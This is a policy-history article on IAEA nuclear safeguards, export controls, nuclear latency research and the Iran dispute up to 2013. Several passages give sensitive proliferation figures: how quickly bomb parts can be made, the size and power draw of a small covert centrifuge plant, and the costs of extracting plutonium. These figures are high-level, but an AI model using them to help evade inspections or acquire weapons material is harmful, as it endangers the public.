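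In 2001 the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, said it had such a system in full operation. A broken pipe later leaked dissolved fuel inside the plant for months before the leak was discovered in 2005, and the spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The staff who kept the nuclear accounts were the first to notice a problem, before any safety alarm, but only eight months after the leak began. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, was supposed to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month.

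The IAEA's other defense is deterrence. A government cannot know in advance which way the measurement errors will fall, or whether a camera will record something suspicious. Even a modest risk of exposure may be too much for a state that depends on foreign fuel and wants to stay on good terms with its neighbors. In its glossary, the Agency expects a "significant deterrent effect" but calls its level "essentially non-quantifiable". The argument is plausible for most states most of the time, but much weaker for a government that expects to have a bomb before anyone can react.

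### Significant quantities and detection goals

In 1977 the IAEA's advisers proposed figures for how much nuclear material matters and how soon inspectors should detect its loss. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers offered these figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The table gives the figures and the IAEA's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

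| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from oxide and other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
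| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The first two quantities allow for material lost in manufacturing. The third is larger because low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, considers all of them too high. His organization estimated that even builders with little technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and proposed cutting the figures for both materials to about an eighth.

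A state that keeps its uranium just below the 20 percent enrichment threshold can accumulate material for several bombs while inspectors apply the least strict of their three goals, which is to detect a loss within a year. For example, about 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which counts as three significant quantities.

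### When a correct finding gives no warning

By the IAEA's own figures, a state could finish the nuclear parts of a bomb before inspectors are due to notice that material is gone. Suppose inspectors visit a store on March 1 and find 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched metal, as declared. The state takes it the next day and could have finished the metal parts by March 12. On April 1 the inspectors return, find the store empty and report the loss. They have met their one-month detection goal, but the parts could have been ready for nearly three weeks.

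The estimate of 7 to 10 days assumes a state that already has the workshops, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. It leaves out transport and final assembly. Few states would be so well prepared, but the estimate is realistic for those that are. Cochran compared it with the making of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945 and concluded that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts within about nine days of receiving the metal.

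When inspectors detect a possible diversion, they first have to rule out a mistake and hear the state's explanation. The Board then has to satisfy itself that there is a case to answer before it goes to the Security Council. After that, according to the IAEA, governments decide what to do. Cochran believes a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and doubts the Agency could even complete its report and pass the case to the Security Council in that time. He adds that inspections are less frequent in practice than the goals imply, because the Agency lacks money and states resist.

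More frequent visits would shorten the delay but could not remove it. Even if inspectors noticed the loss on the day it happened, a state with a ready stock of bomb material might need only a week or two to build a bomb, while governments might take months to agree on sanctions. Governments would have more time only if the state held less material, or held it in a form that takes longer to turn into a weapon, and safeguards agreements require neither.

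In 1968, State Department planners privately warned their superiors that treaty members could come within weeks of a nuclear arsenal, according to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004).

### Inspecting an enrichment plant

Enrichment plants pose a different problem for inspectors, because a civilian plant normally contains no bomb material to steal but could start making some. In the early 1980s six countries with an interest in centrifuges (the United States, Japan, Australia, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands) agreed on an approach in which inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out, and occasionally visit the centrifuge halls at short notice. Operators wanted to keep their centrifuge designs secret, so they obtained up to two hours to cover sensitive equipment before inspectors came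 in. The negotiators judged this too short to hide evidence of highly enriched uranium.

Cochran quotes an analysis by Miller, who thought that dust sampling had greatly improved the chance of detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium in a declared plant. Miller was less confident about low-enriched uranium, because the Agency could not then verify a plant's enrichment capacity. An operator could understate it, feed in undeclared uranium between visits and remove the extra product, which a hidden plant could enrich further.

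A hidden enrichment plant could be small. Miller estimates that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year from natural uranium would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court. It would release very little uranium into the air because its equipment runs at low pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in. The plant could be even smaller if the operator started with diverted reactor-grade uranium.

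An operator can also switch a declared plant to weapons work without hiding anything. Centrifuges contain little gas, so a centrifuge plant settles into steady production within hours of a change, while the older diffusion plants needed months. Inspectors might see the change quickly but would have no power to stop it.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and correctly found that the declared fuel was in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on undeclared enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at larger sites elsewhere. Their main method separated uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used the same technique for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few people outside Iraq expected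 anyone to revive it.

The inspectors had not been looking for such a program. Under their agreements with states, they could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but they had little information about where to go. The IAEA also distributed its effort largely according to how much nuclear material a country had, so it spent much of its time in Japan, West Germany and Canada. Iraq had little declared material and received few visits.

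After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers to search Iraq that no safeguards agreement provides, and the inspectors uncovered the program's enrichment work. The IAEA found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement and reported the violation to the Council the same year.

Iraq had also tried to use the fuel that inspectors knew about. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the government started a crash program to build a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied under safeguards. It planned to take the fuel between two inspections and extract the uranium before other governments could respond. The war ended the attempt before Iraq had a weapon.

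The crash program directly tests the idea that safeguards deter diversion by detecting it. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing at their next visit, so the Iraqi government could not have expected to keep the diversion secret for long. It was already under UN sanctions and facing a possible war, and the prospect of discovery did not deter it from trying. Its engineers would probably have needed more time than the IAEA's table allows, because they had not finished and tested the rest of the bomb. A better-prepared state could have avoided that delay.

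Iraq's covert enrichment also raised the legal question of whether it had "diverted" material that it never declared. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that limiting the term to declared material makes no sense, because a state could then escape the ban on weapons by declaring nothing. He points out that the Agency acted on the wider meaning in Iraq in 1991 and in North Korea in 1993.

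In North Korea, inspectors' samples suggested that the government had separated plutonium more often than it had reported. The government then refused access to two sites where inspectors expected to find evidence. The inspectors could not prove diversion, but the model agreement allows the Board to report a state when the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson thinks the Board still needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not, and should investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

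### The search for what states do not declare

After Iraq, few governments still believed that monitoring declared plants was enough. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a paper by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the misuse of known material and plants as "probably not the most important part" of the proliferation problem.

The IAEA made some changes under its existing authority. In 1992 its Board asked states to send preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. Previously, a state could wait until shortly before nuclear material arrived. According to the Department of Energy, the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to improve safeguards, in 1993, and the Board confirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is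 correct if the material it lists is where the state says, in the stated amount, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors had repeatedly found Iraq's declaration correct, but it was very incomplete.

To check that a state's declarations were complete, inspectors needed information that the 1971 model did not require states to give, so the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste that still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It must also report on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and on factories that make important equipment, including centrifuge parts. Inspectors who know about a centrifuge factory can ask what happened to any output that is not at the enrichment plant, instead of taking the state's word for how many centrifuges it has built.

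The Protocol also gives inspectors what the IAEA calls complementary access. They can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, or places elsewhere if they have questions about the state's declaration, and take dust samples there. Analysts at headquarters compare the state's reports with satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. In 1999 the Agency concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities.

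When such a search finds nothing, the result is less certain than a count of fuel assemblies. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Protocol could not ensure that inspectors would discover every undeclared activity. A small centrifuge plant could be in an ordinary industrial building, and inspectors need some reason to look there. The Protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its measures in 2021.

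Its success can even lead to less inspection of declared plants. Once the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may allow itself more time to detect a diversion and visit some facilities less often. The Agency reasons that a state without secret plants would have nowhere to process diverted material. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors can be sure of finding every secret plant or ruling out help from another country. If inspectors miss a secret plant, a diversion from a declared one could also go unnoticed for longer.

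The Protocol required states to declare more but did not limit what they could own. A state must report the factory that makes its centrifuges, but it may build as many centrifuges as it likes and may still enrich and stockpile uranium under inspection.

The Protocol's new powers may have made the declared route more attractive by comparison, because they increased the risk that a hidden plant would meet the fate of Iraq's program. A government that wants a weapons option can still lawfully build the plant openly, call it civilian and admit the inspectors.

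## 1974 to 2026: attempts to limit who can enrich, and whether latency leads to weapons

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that its government called peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had not joined the NPT, but it had promised both suppliers to use their help only for peaceful purposes.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, several governments tried to limit which countries could make bomb material at all, rather than rely on inspections alone. They restricted exports, asked other countries to promise not to enrich, and offered fuel from shared plants and reserves. The restrictions greatly reduced the legal trade in enrichment and reprocessing plants, but some governments that badly wanted the technology found other ways to get it. Researchers still disagree about how much the spread of latency matters, since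 most countries that acquired it never built a bomb.

### How India shortened the time it needed

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence failures, traced India's path to its 1974 nuclear test in a 1978 summary that Zarate and Sokolski reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). In 1956, India decided to produce and separate plutonium, long before it decided to make an explosive. By 1965 it had separated plutonium at its Phoenix plant, although it had no operating power reactor. The official purpose was to fuel a future breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it burns, but such a reactor was still a remote prospect in the 1970s.

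China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Soon afterwards India's prime minister apparently allowed Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, to begin work that would shorten the time needed to build a nuclear explosive. Bhabha said India could make a bomb in 18 months. By the spring of 1966 some Indians were claiming it would take only six months.

Wohlstetter thought the common description of such a country as "keeping its options open" was misleading, because every sovereign government can change its mind and start a weapons program. India had gone further by steadily reducing the time it would need, while its government said, and possibly believed, that it would not build a bomb. She argued that once that time was short, a minor event could lead the government to build one. As late as 1973, a specialist reported a consensus among US experts that India would not explode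 a nuclear device.

The US government had told India since 1966 that it did not consider any nuclear explosive peaceful. India had never accepted this reading of its agreements, so it could argue that it had broken none of them. The United States was reluctant to impose sanctions for an ambiguous violation, partly because sanctions would also have hurt American companies.

### "Without quite breaking the rules"

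Her husband, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, generalized the point in a 1976 essay, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules". He predicted that within about ten years many countries could come "within hours of a bomb" without diverting any material or plainly breaking an agreement.

He compared such a country with the United States in the spring of 1947. The American plutonium bombs of that time were stored in pieces, and workers had to glue the explosives together with slow-drying adhesive. Even a skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the country then had no skilled teams. A state without nuclear weapons could therefore lawfully come closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the world's only nuclear power had been. (The comparison concerns assembly time. The United States also had a tested design, which a newcomer would lack.)

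Wohlstetter was mainly worried about plutonium, because governments then expected to separate it from spent fuel and reuse it in ordinary reactors. The table gives his estimates, at 1976 prices, of the work that would remain.

| Where the plutonium is | Remaining work | Facility needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spent reactor fuel | Chemical separation by remote control, behind six or seven feet of shielding | A plant costing $75 million to $100 million |
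| Fresh fuel made of plutonium and uranium | Chemical separation without heavy shielding | A laboratory costing about $235,000, for 5 kg a day |
| Stocks of separated plutonium compounds | Conversion to metal in a sealed glove box, in a week at most | A facility costing about $1.4 million |

A country that bought fresh plutonium fuel could come close to a bomb without owning a reprocessing plant. Wohlstetter criticized proposals for multinational centers that would separate plutonium and ship it to customers as fuel, because the centers would distribute bomb material under an international label.

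Many people in the nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors was useless for weapons. Fuel that stays in a reactor for long builds up plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Wohlstetter answered with a memorandum that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in July 1945. Oppenheimer put the chance of a disappointing explosion from the first plutonium bomb at 12 percent, and of one below 1,000 tons of TNT at about 2 percent. Barring a mechanical failure, he did not expect a result much below 1,000 tons. More plutonium-240 would make a weak explosion more likely, but it would not lower this minimum in a bomb of that design.

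A weak nuclear explosion is also more destructive than the drop in its energy suggests, because the area that the blast destroys grows with the energy raised to the power of two thirds:

*(1 kiloton ÷ 8 kilotons)^(2/3) = 1/4*

A bomb that releases one eighth of the expected energy would still destroy a quarter of the expected area. An army planning precise strikes might reject such a weapon, but a government that wanted to threaten a city could use it.

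Wohlstetter did not think that every country able to build a bomb would do so. He recalled that in 1960 the writer C. P. Snow had predicted that a dozen or more states would have nuclear weapons within about six years, yet only three new countries had tested one in the 22 years after Britain did. Such forecasts had ignored alliances, costs and political will. But a country close to a bomb needs less reason to finish it, and he thought civilian programs were bringing many countries close.

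He wanted export agreements to treat accumulating readily usable bomb material as a violation in itself, "whether accounted for or not". He also proposed refusing to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, selling low-enriched fuel to countries that promised not to acquire such plants, and taking back the spent fuel. He thought security guarantees would reduce allies' desire for weapons. He argued that the economic sacrifice would be small, because reusing plutonium could change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 percent even if separating it cost nothing. Governments later adopted several of these ideas, but no general rule against accumulating bomb material.

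### What suppliers agreed not to sell

In the mid-1970s France was negotiating sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, and West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fred McGoldrick, a former US nuclear negotiator, notes that the countries seeking the technology had no commercial reason for it. After India's test, the United States persuaded the other main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group (McGoldrick 2011, *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*).

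The group agreed on its first guidelines in 1977 and published them in 1978, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Its members keep a common list of nuclear goods and license their export under national law. They may sell these goods only if the buyer promises not to use them in explosives and accepts safeguards. Since 1992 the buyer has normally needed safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The members also promised extra "restraint" in exports for enrichment and reprocessing, though the guidelines are not legally binding.

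The early results were substantial. France announced in December 1976 that it would stop authorizing sales of reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977. South Korea and Taiwan did not get their French plants. McGoldrick found only a few legal transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology by members in the years before 2011, all to states that already had such technology.

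Illegal and uncontrolled trade was much harder to stop. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq bought equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses from companies in Germany and elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* calls Khan's sales to Iran and North Korea the most egregious failures of 30 years of effort to limit access to enrichment. The guidelines probably delayed some programs and made them more expensive, but a government willing to buy secretly could get around the guidelines.

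When Khan's network came to light, President George W. Bush proposed in February 2004 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country without a full-scale, working plant. Most members preferred conditions to a ban, and the group took seven years to agree on them. Canada wanted to be able to buy centrifuges and improve them. Argentina and Brazil would not accept the Additional Protocol as a condition. Turkey objected to a test of regional stability because other governments might consider its region unstable. South Africa wanted no condition beyond membership of the NPT.

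The group finally adopted new rules in June 2011, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Carnegie Endowment called them a "patchwork compromise". The version in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) allows a transfer only if the buyer belongs to the NPT, complies with it, and is not under investigation for a serious breach of safeguards. The buyer must also have an Additional Protocol or, until it does, another arrangement that the IAEA has approved, such as the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil. McGoldrick points out that this inspectorate lacks the Protocol's powers to look for undeclared activities. The rules no longer include the test of regional stability, and each supplier may consider "any relevant factors" at its own discretion.

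Under the guidelines, suppliers of enrichment plants should also seek a binding promise that the buyer will not enrich above 20 percent. For established technologies, they should deliver the machines as a "black box", so that the buyer can run them without learning how to make them. The black box mainly obstructs the covert path, because the buyer cannot easily copy the plant at a secret site. The 20 percent limit does less to prevent breakout, because the guidelines do not limit how much uranium the buyer can stockpile below that level or how many centrifuges it can have.

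### Consent rights and the promise not to enrich

The United States also controls what other countries may do with its nuclear exports. A 1978 law tightened the terms for nuclear cooperation agreements, known as "123 agreements" after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Under these terms, a partner needs US consent to enrich or reprocess material that came from the United States or was used or produced in American-supplied reactors. The law also ends US nuclear cooperation with countries that make certain deals to transfer reprocessing technology.

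These consent rights let Washington block a plant before it produces anything, if the plant would use American material. A country that enriches its own uranium in its own centrifuges does not need permission, although it may lose US cooperation. Washington has applied its rights unevenly. It gave Japan long-term approval for reprocessing in 1988 but has not given South Korea the same freedom. South Koreans were already complaining about unequal treatment in 1976, according to Albert Wohlstetter.

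In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. It buys its fuel abroad, and has since built four large power reactors with a South Korean company. The promise limits latency more directly than any supplier guideline, because the country has no enrichment plant to turn to weapons work. If its government changed its mind, it would first have to build or buy one, which would probably take years and would give the kind of early warning that the consultants of 1946 had wanted.

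American officials called the agreement a "gold standard", but few countries have followed it. Taiwan, which depends heavily on US protection, accepted a similar term. The Emirates' promise also depends partly on what the United States offers their neighbors, because they obtained a clause that lets them ask for new terms if another country in the Middle East gets a more favorable agreement.

### Shared plants and the fuel bank

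Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in 2003 that only plants under multinational control should enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and that countries should share the fuel. Unlike Bush's proposal, his would also have applied to countries that already had plants.

ElBaradei asked a group of experts from 26 countries to study how it could work. Their 2005 report recommended voluntary steps for governments and companies: strengthening commercial supply contracts, creating supply guarantees with the IAEA's help, converting national plants to shared ownership, or building new plants jointly. If nuclear power expanded greatly, stronger arrangements might follow. Bruno Pellaud, who chaired the group, argued that partners working in the same plant would watch one another closely.

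Joint ownership already existed in Europe, where Urenco enriches uranium for British, Dutch and German owners. A government that seized such a plant would break its agreements with its partners, who would know at once. But shared plants can spread knowledge. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. A newer venture at Angarsk in Siberia avoids this by selling other countries a share in the business while Russia keeps the technology. McGoldrick thinks the Angarsk venture persuaded Kazakhstan and Ukraine not to pursue enrichment, but it did not persuade Iran. He found that the countries that owned plants had little enthusiasm for ElBaradei's wider plan.

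A fuel bank requires less of governments. It is a reserve of low-enriched uranium for a country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organization, offered $50 million towards a bank run by the IAEA. Several developing countries delayed the plan, but the Board of Governors approved it in December 2010. The storage building in eastern Kazakhstan opened in August 2017, and the uranium arrived two years later. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor.

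Countries can use the bank without giving up enrichment. This made the plan easier to approve, but it also means the bank cannot directly limit latency. It can only remove one reason to enrich, the fear of losing access to fuel. The ordinary fuel market already works well for most countries, and McGoldrick lists other motives for building an enrichment plant, including prestige, export sales, the demands of a powerful nuclear bureaucracy, and the wish for a weapons option. A government that enriches to keep a weapons option open would gain nothing from a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel.

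### Haves and have-nots

Many governments object that these measures divide NPT members without nuclear weapons into those that may enrich, such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, and those that started later and are told to buy fuel from them or from the nuclear powers. Critics in the developing world suspect the suppliers of protecting their markets and fear that their countries will become dependent on a few companies. South Africa and the Netherlands argued in the suppliers group that any state in good standing is entitled to the technology, although the Netherlands already had it.

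Iran's experience shows that the fear of dependence has some basis. After the 1979 revolution, German companies stopped work on its Bushehr power station, the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and France did not deliver uranium that Iran believed it was owed. In 2008 suppliers also exempted India from their own rule requiring safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, although they had formed their group in response to India's nuclear test.

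Defenders of these limits reply that the NPT does not require any supplier to sell a centrifuge plant, and that most countries lose little if they are refused one. A plant serving only a few reactors would be hard to run commercially, and McGoldrick found that very few countries without a centrifuge plant were seriously interested in building one. Countries without plants also benefit when their neighbors have none, because each new plant gives others in the region a reason to build their own.

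This reply is convincing for a country with two or three reactors but much weaker for one with a large nuclear industry. It also does not explain why the existing owners should keep what they ask others to give up. ElBaradei's plan would have addressed that complaint, but it needed the owners' consent.

### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Saudi Arabia plans to build power reactors and has long resisted the terms the Emirates accepted. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In January 2025 its energy minister said the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. That November the United States and Saudi Arabia announced they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. They promised strong non-proliferation standards, but the announcement included no Saudi promise not to enrich.

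Letting Saudi Arabia enrich uranium would probably have effects beyond the kingdom. The Emirates could ask for the same terms, and Iran could point out that the United States was accepting enrichment across the Gulf while opposing it in Iran. One compromise would be a plant on Saudi soil that American staff ran without giving Saudis access to the centrifuge technology. This would make the centrifuges hard for the Saudi government to copy, but it could still try to seize the plant.

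South Korea has a stronger commercial case for enrichment. It runs more than 20 power reactors, exports others, and imports all its enriched uranium. In 1992 it agreed with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea has since built both and produced nuclear weapons. When the United States proposed in 2008 that suppliers refuse these technologies to countries that had renounced them, South Korea objected and the proposal was dropped from the draft.

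In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up its French reprocessing plant. In a joint fact sheet on trade and security published with South Korea in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes, subject to US law and the existing cooperation agreement. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, whose fuel could fall under the safeguards exemption for naval reactors.

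An enrichment plant would make South Korea less dependent on foreign fuel and bring it closer to a bomb. Many of its politicians openly want both. An American veto has been one of the main barriers to such a plant, so relaxing it would matter more than changing the supplier guidelines.

### How many latent states built weapons

Since about 2015, political scientists have had data to test whether latency leads to weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, assuming that a country without one was very unlikely to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They searched trade journals, official records and other sources for such plants from 1939 to 2012, and required at least two independent sources for each. They found 241 plants. Thirty-one countries had developed the capacity to make bomb material, and ten of them later acquired nuclear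 weapons.

Other counts are similar. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 latent countries, and a version of the data published by Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253 plants. The large increase in plutonium states that Albert Wohlstetter had described did not happen. The number of countries with working plants stayed roughly level from the early 1970s, peaking at 22 countries and 99 plants in 1987. His figures had described what would happen if governments carried out their plans, but many canceled them, partly under American pressure.

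About two thirds of latent countries, then, never built a bomb. But this count includes countries that could not have built one quickly. Fuhrmann and Tkach treat any country with a working plant as latent, and 40 percent of the plants were only laboratories. Yugoslavia, for example, could separate only small amounts of plutonium. Counting only countries with large plants or enough material for a bomb could give a different proportion.

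There is also a selection effect, because countries do not acquire these plants at random. Fuhrmann and Tkach classify 22 of the 31 countries as having built at least one plant with a military purpose. All ten that acquired weapons belong to this group, so about 45 percent of it succeeded. None of the nine countries with purely civilian plants did. The intention to build a bomb may therefore explain both the plant and the weapon. (The division is partly circular, since a plant counts as military if it made bomb material.)

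The same caution applies to the countries that stopped. Japan and the Netherlands had American protection, which reduced their need for a weapon. Iraq wanted one but lost a war before it could build it. We cannot infer from their restraint or failure what an unprotected country would do with the same plants. The data also end in 2012, and a country that was latent then could still build a bomb.

The best evidence that latency itself makes a bomb more likely comes from individual cases. India acquired its plutonium plant first and decided to build a nuclear explosive later, after its rivalry with China had deepened. McGoldrick argues that such plants make it easier for advocates of nuclear weapons to win over their leaders. He sees little sign of a similar effect from power reactors alone. This suggests that latency rarely creates the wish for a bomb but makes that wish easier to act on.

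### Protection without a weapon

Latency might give a country some of the protection that a bomb would, even if the country never builds one. An attacker may fear that a latent country will assemble a bomb during a long war, or decide to build one afterwards.

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested the idea with an existing statistical model of military disputes from 1945 to 2000. Each observation is a pair of countries in one year, one the possible attacker and the other the possible target. The model accounts for other influences on conflict, and they added whether each country was latent. They found that latency reduced a target's chance of facing a dispute by nearly 40 percent. The result held when they also accounted for active weapons programs, which by themselves had no clear effect on whether a country was targeted.

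Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this finding lost statistical significance once weapons programs were accounted for. Countries with such programs were more likely to start disputes.

These are relative changes in a small risk, since most pairs of countries have no military dispute in a given year. Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings "far from definitive" and say the correlation they found may not be causal. Latent countries may differ from others in ways the model does not capture, such as the strength of their diplomacy or the quality of their alliances.

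Other scholars doubt that a country can deter anyone unless it has a weapon it can deliver, and they expect latency to attract sanctions and preventive strikes. Mehta and Whitlark set out both positions in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) and tested them by comparing several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. Their design is broader than a test of disputes alone, which matters because a country might be safer from invasion but still face sanctions over its program.

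Fuhrmann returned to the subject in *Influence without Arms* (2024), which combines statistics with case studies. He concludes that latency can strengthen deterrence and give a country more influence, but can also set off arms races and conflict. Which effect prevails depends on the circumstances, so the average effect across all latent countries is a poor predictor of the effect in any one country.

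### Bargaining with latency, and attacks on it

A latent country can also ask for something in return for restraint. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, examined records of US diplomatic behavior and found that the United States was more cooperative toward countries with openly acknowledged laboratory-scale plants. They attribute this to other governments' uncertainty about what the owner of a small plant intends. This too is a correlation, and the United States may have cooperated more with these countries because they were open about their programs.

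In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe used case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to examine when a country can use the possibility of a bomb to win concessions from a much stronger one. The country has to convince the stronger one that it might build a bomb if refused, and that it will not build one if it gets what it wants. If it has too little technology, its threat is empty, but if it has too much, its promise of restraint is hard to believe because it could quickly break it. Volpe argues that a country has the most leverage around the point when it becomes able to produce bomb material, and that going further can weaken its bargaining position.

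Volpe studied only four cases, all countries that had tried this, so they cannot establish how often it works. But his argument helps explain why a government might go years without building a bomb while still expanding its plants. It also gives other countries a reason to act early, before a promise of restraint loses its value.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to prevent either country from using it for weapons. Such attacks are too rare to much affect an average over thousands of pairs of countries, but they matter far more to the country attacked than a lower risk of ordinary disputes. They can also change how a country pursues its program. The Iraqi reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and after the bombing Iraq put much of its effort into the secret enrichment program that inspectors uncovered in 1991.

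## 2002 to 2018: breakout time and the nuclear deal with Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group said at a press conference that Iran had been building nuclear plants, including a centrifuge plant at Natanz, without informing the IAEA. The US government already knew of at least some of this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

The dispute began over what Iran had failed to report and later became a negotiation over how much enrichment Iran could have. In 2015, Iran and six powers agreed on numerical limits designed around breakout time.

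### What Iran had violated

Inspectors visited the newly revealed sites in February 2003. Until that month, Iran did not have to describe a new plant more than 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so building Natanz in secret was probably not a violation in itself.

The violations inspectors did find concerned undeclared material. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported that Iran had imported natural uranium and processed it without telling the Agency. Iran had also tested centrifuges with imported uranium gas, tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and separated plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor in Tehran. It had concealed the laboratories where it did some of this work. Iran could lawfully have done such work for peaceful purposes under inspection if it had declared the material and the sites.

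In October 2003 Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. On September 24 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement, citing the failures ElBaradei had reported. The Board also urged Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, but Iran had no legal duty to do so.

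The Board reported the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Later that year Resolution 1696 made the suspension legally binding, and four later resolutions imposed sanctions. The Council still acknowledged Iran's rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran continued to enrich uranium, which violated the Council's orders although Iran's safeguards agreement still allowed it.

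| What Iran did | Whether the rules allowed it |
|---|---|
| Tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium | No. The safeguards agreement required a declaration. |
| Enriched declared uranium at Natanz | The safeguards agreement allowed it. From 2006 the Security Council prohibited it. |
| Built a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, without telling the IAEA until September 2009 | The IAEA called this inconsistent with Iran's safeguards obligations. Iran said it had returned to the 180-day rule in 2007. |
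| Began enriching to nearly 20 percent in 2010 | The safeguards agreement set no limit on the level, but Iran may have broken it by giving inspectors too little notice. The Council's prohibition still applied. |

In 2007 US intelligence also concluded that Iranian military bodies had worked to develop nuclear weapons under government direction until the fall of 2003. The IAEA reported in December 2015 that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Iran denied doing any such work. If the evidence was correct, Iran may have violated the treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons, which is more serious than a reporting failure. But the IAEA has little authority to investigate weapons research that does not involve nuclear material.

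### Why negotiators aimed for one year

The UN demand that Iran stop all enrichment did not halt the program. By November 2013 Iran had installed 18,472 first-generation centrifuges (IR-1s) and about 1,000 of a more powerful model. It also had about 7,150 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and 196 kg enriched to nearly 20 percent. These figures come from *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a Belfer Center guide for the US Congress by experts from both parties and from abroad. Its chapter *Uranium* put Iran's breakout time in 2013 at one to two months.

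That November the six powers (the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany and the United Kingdom) signed an interim agreement with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, they accepted that a final settlement would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits", but they still had to decide what those limits would be.

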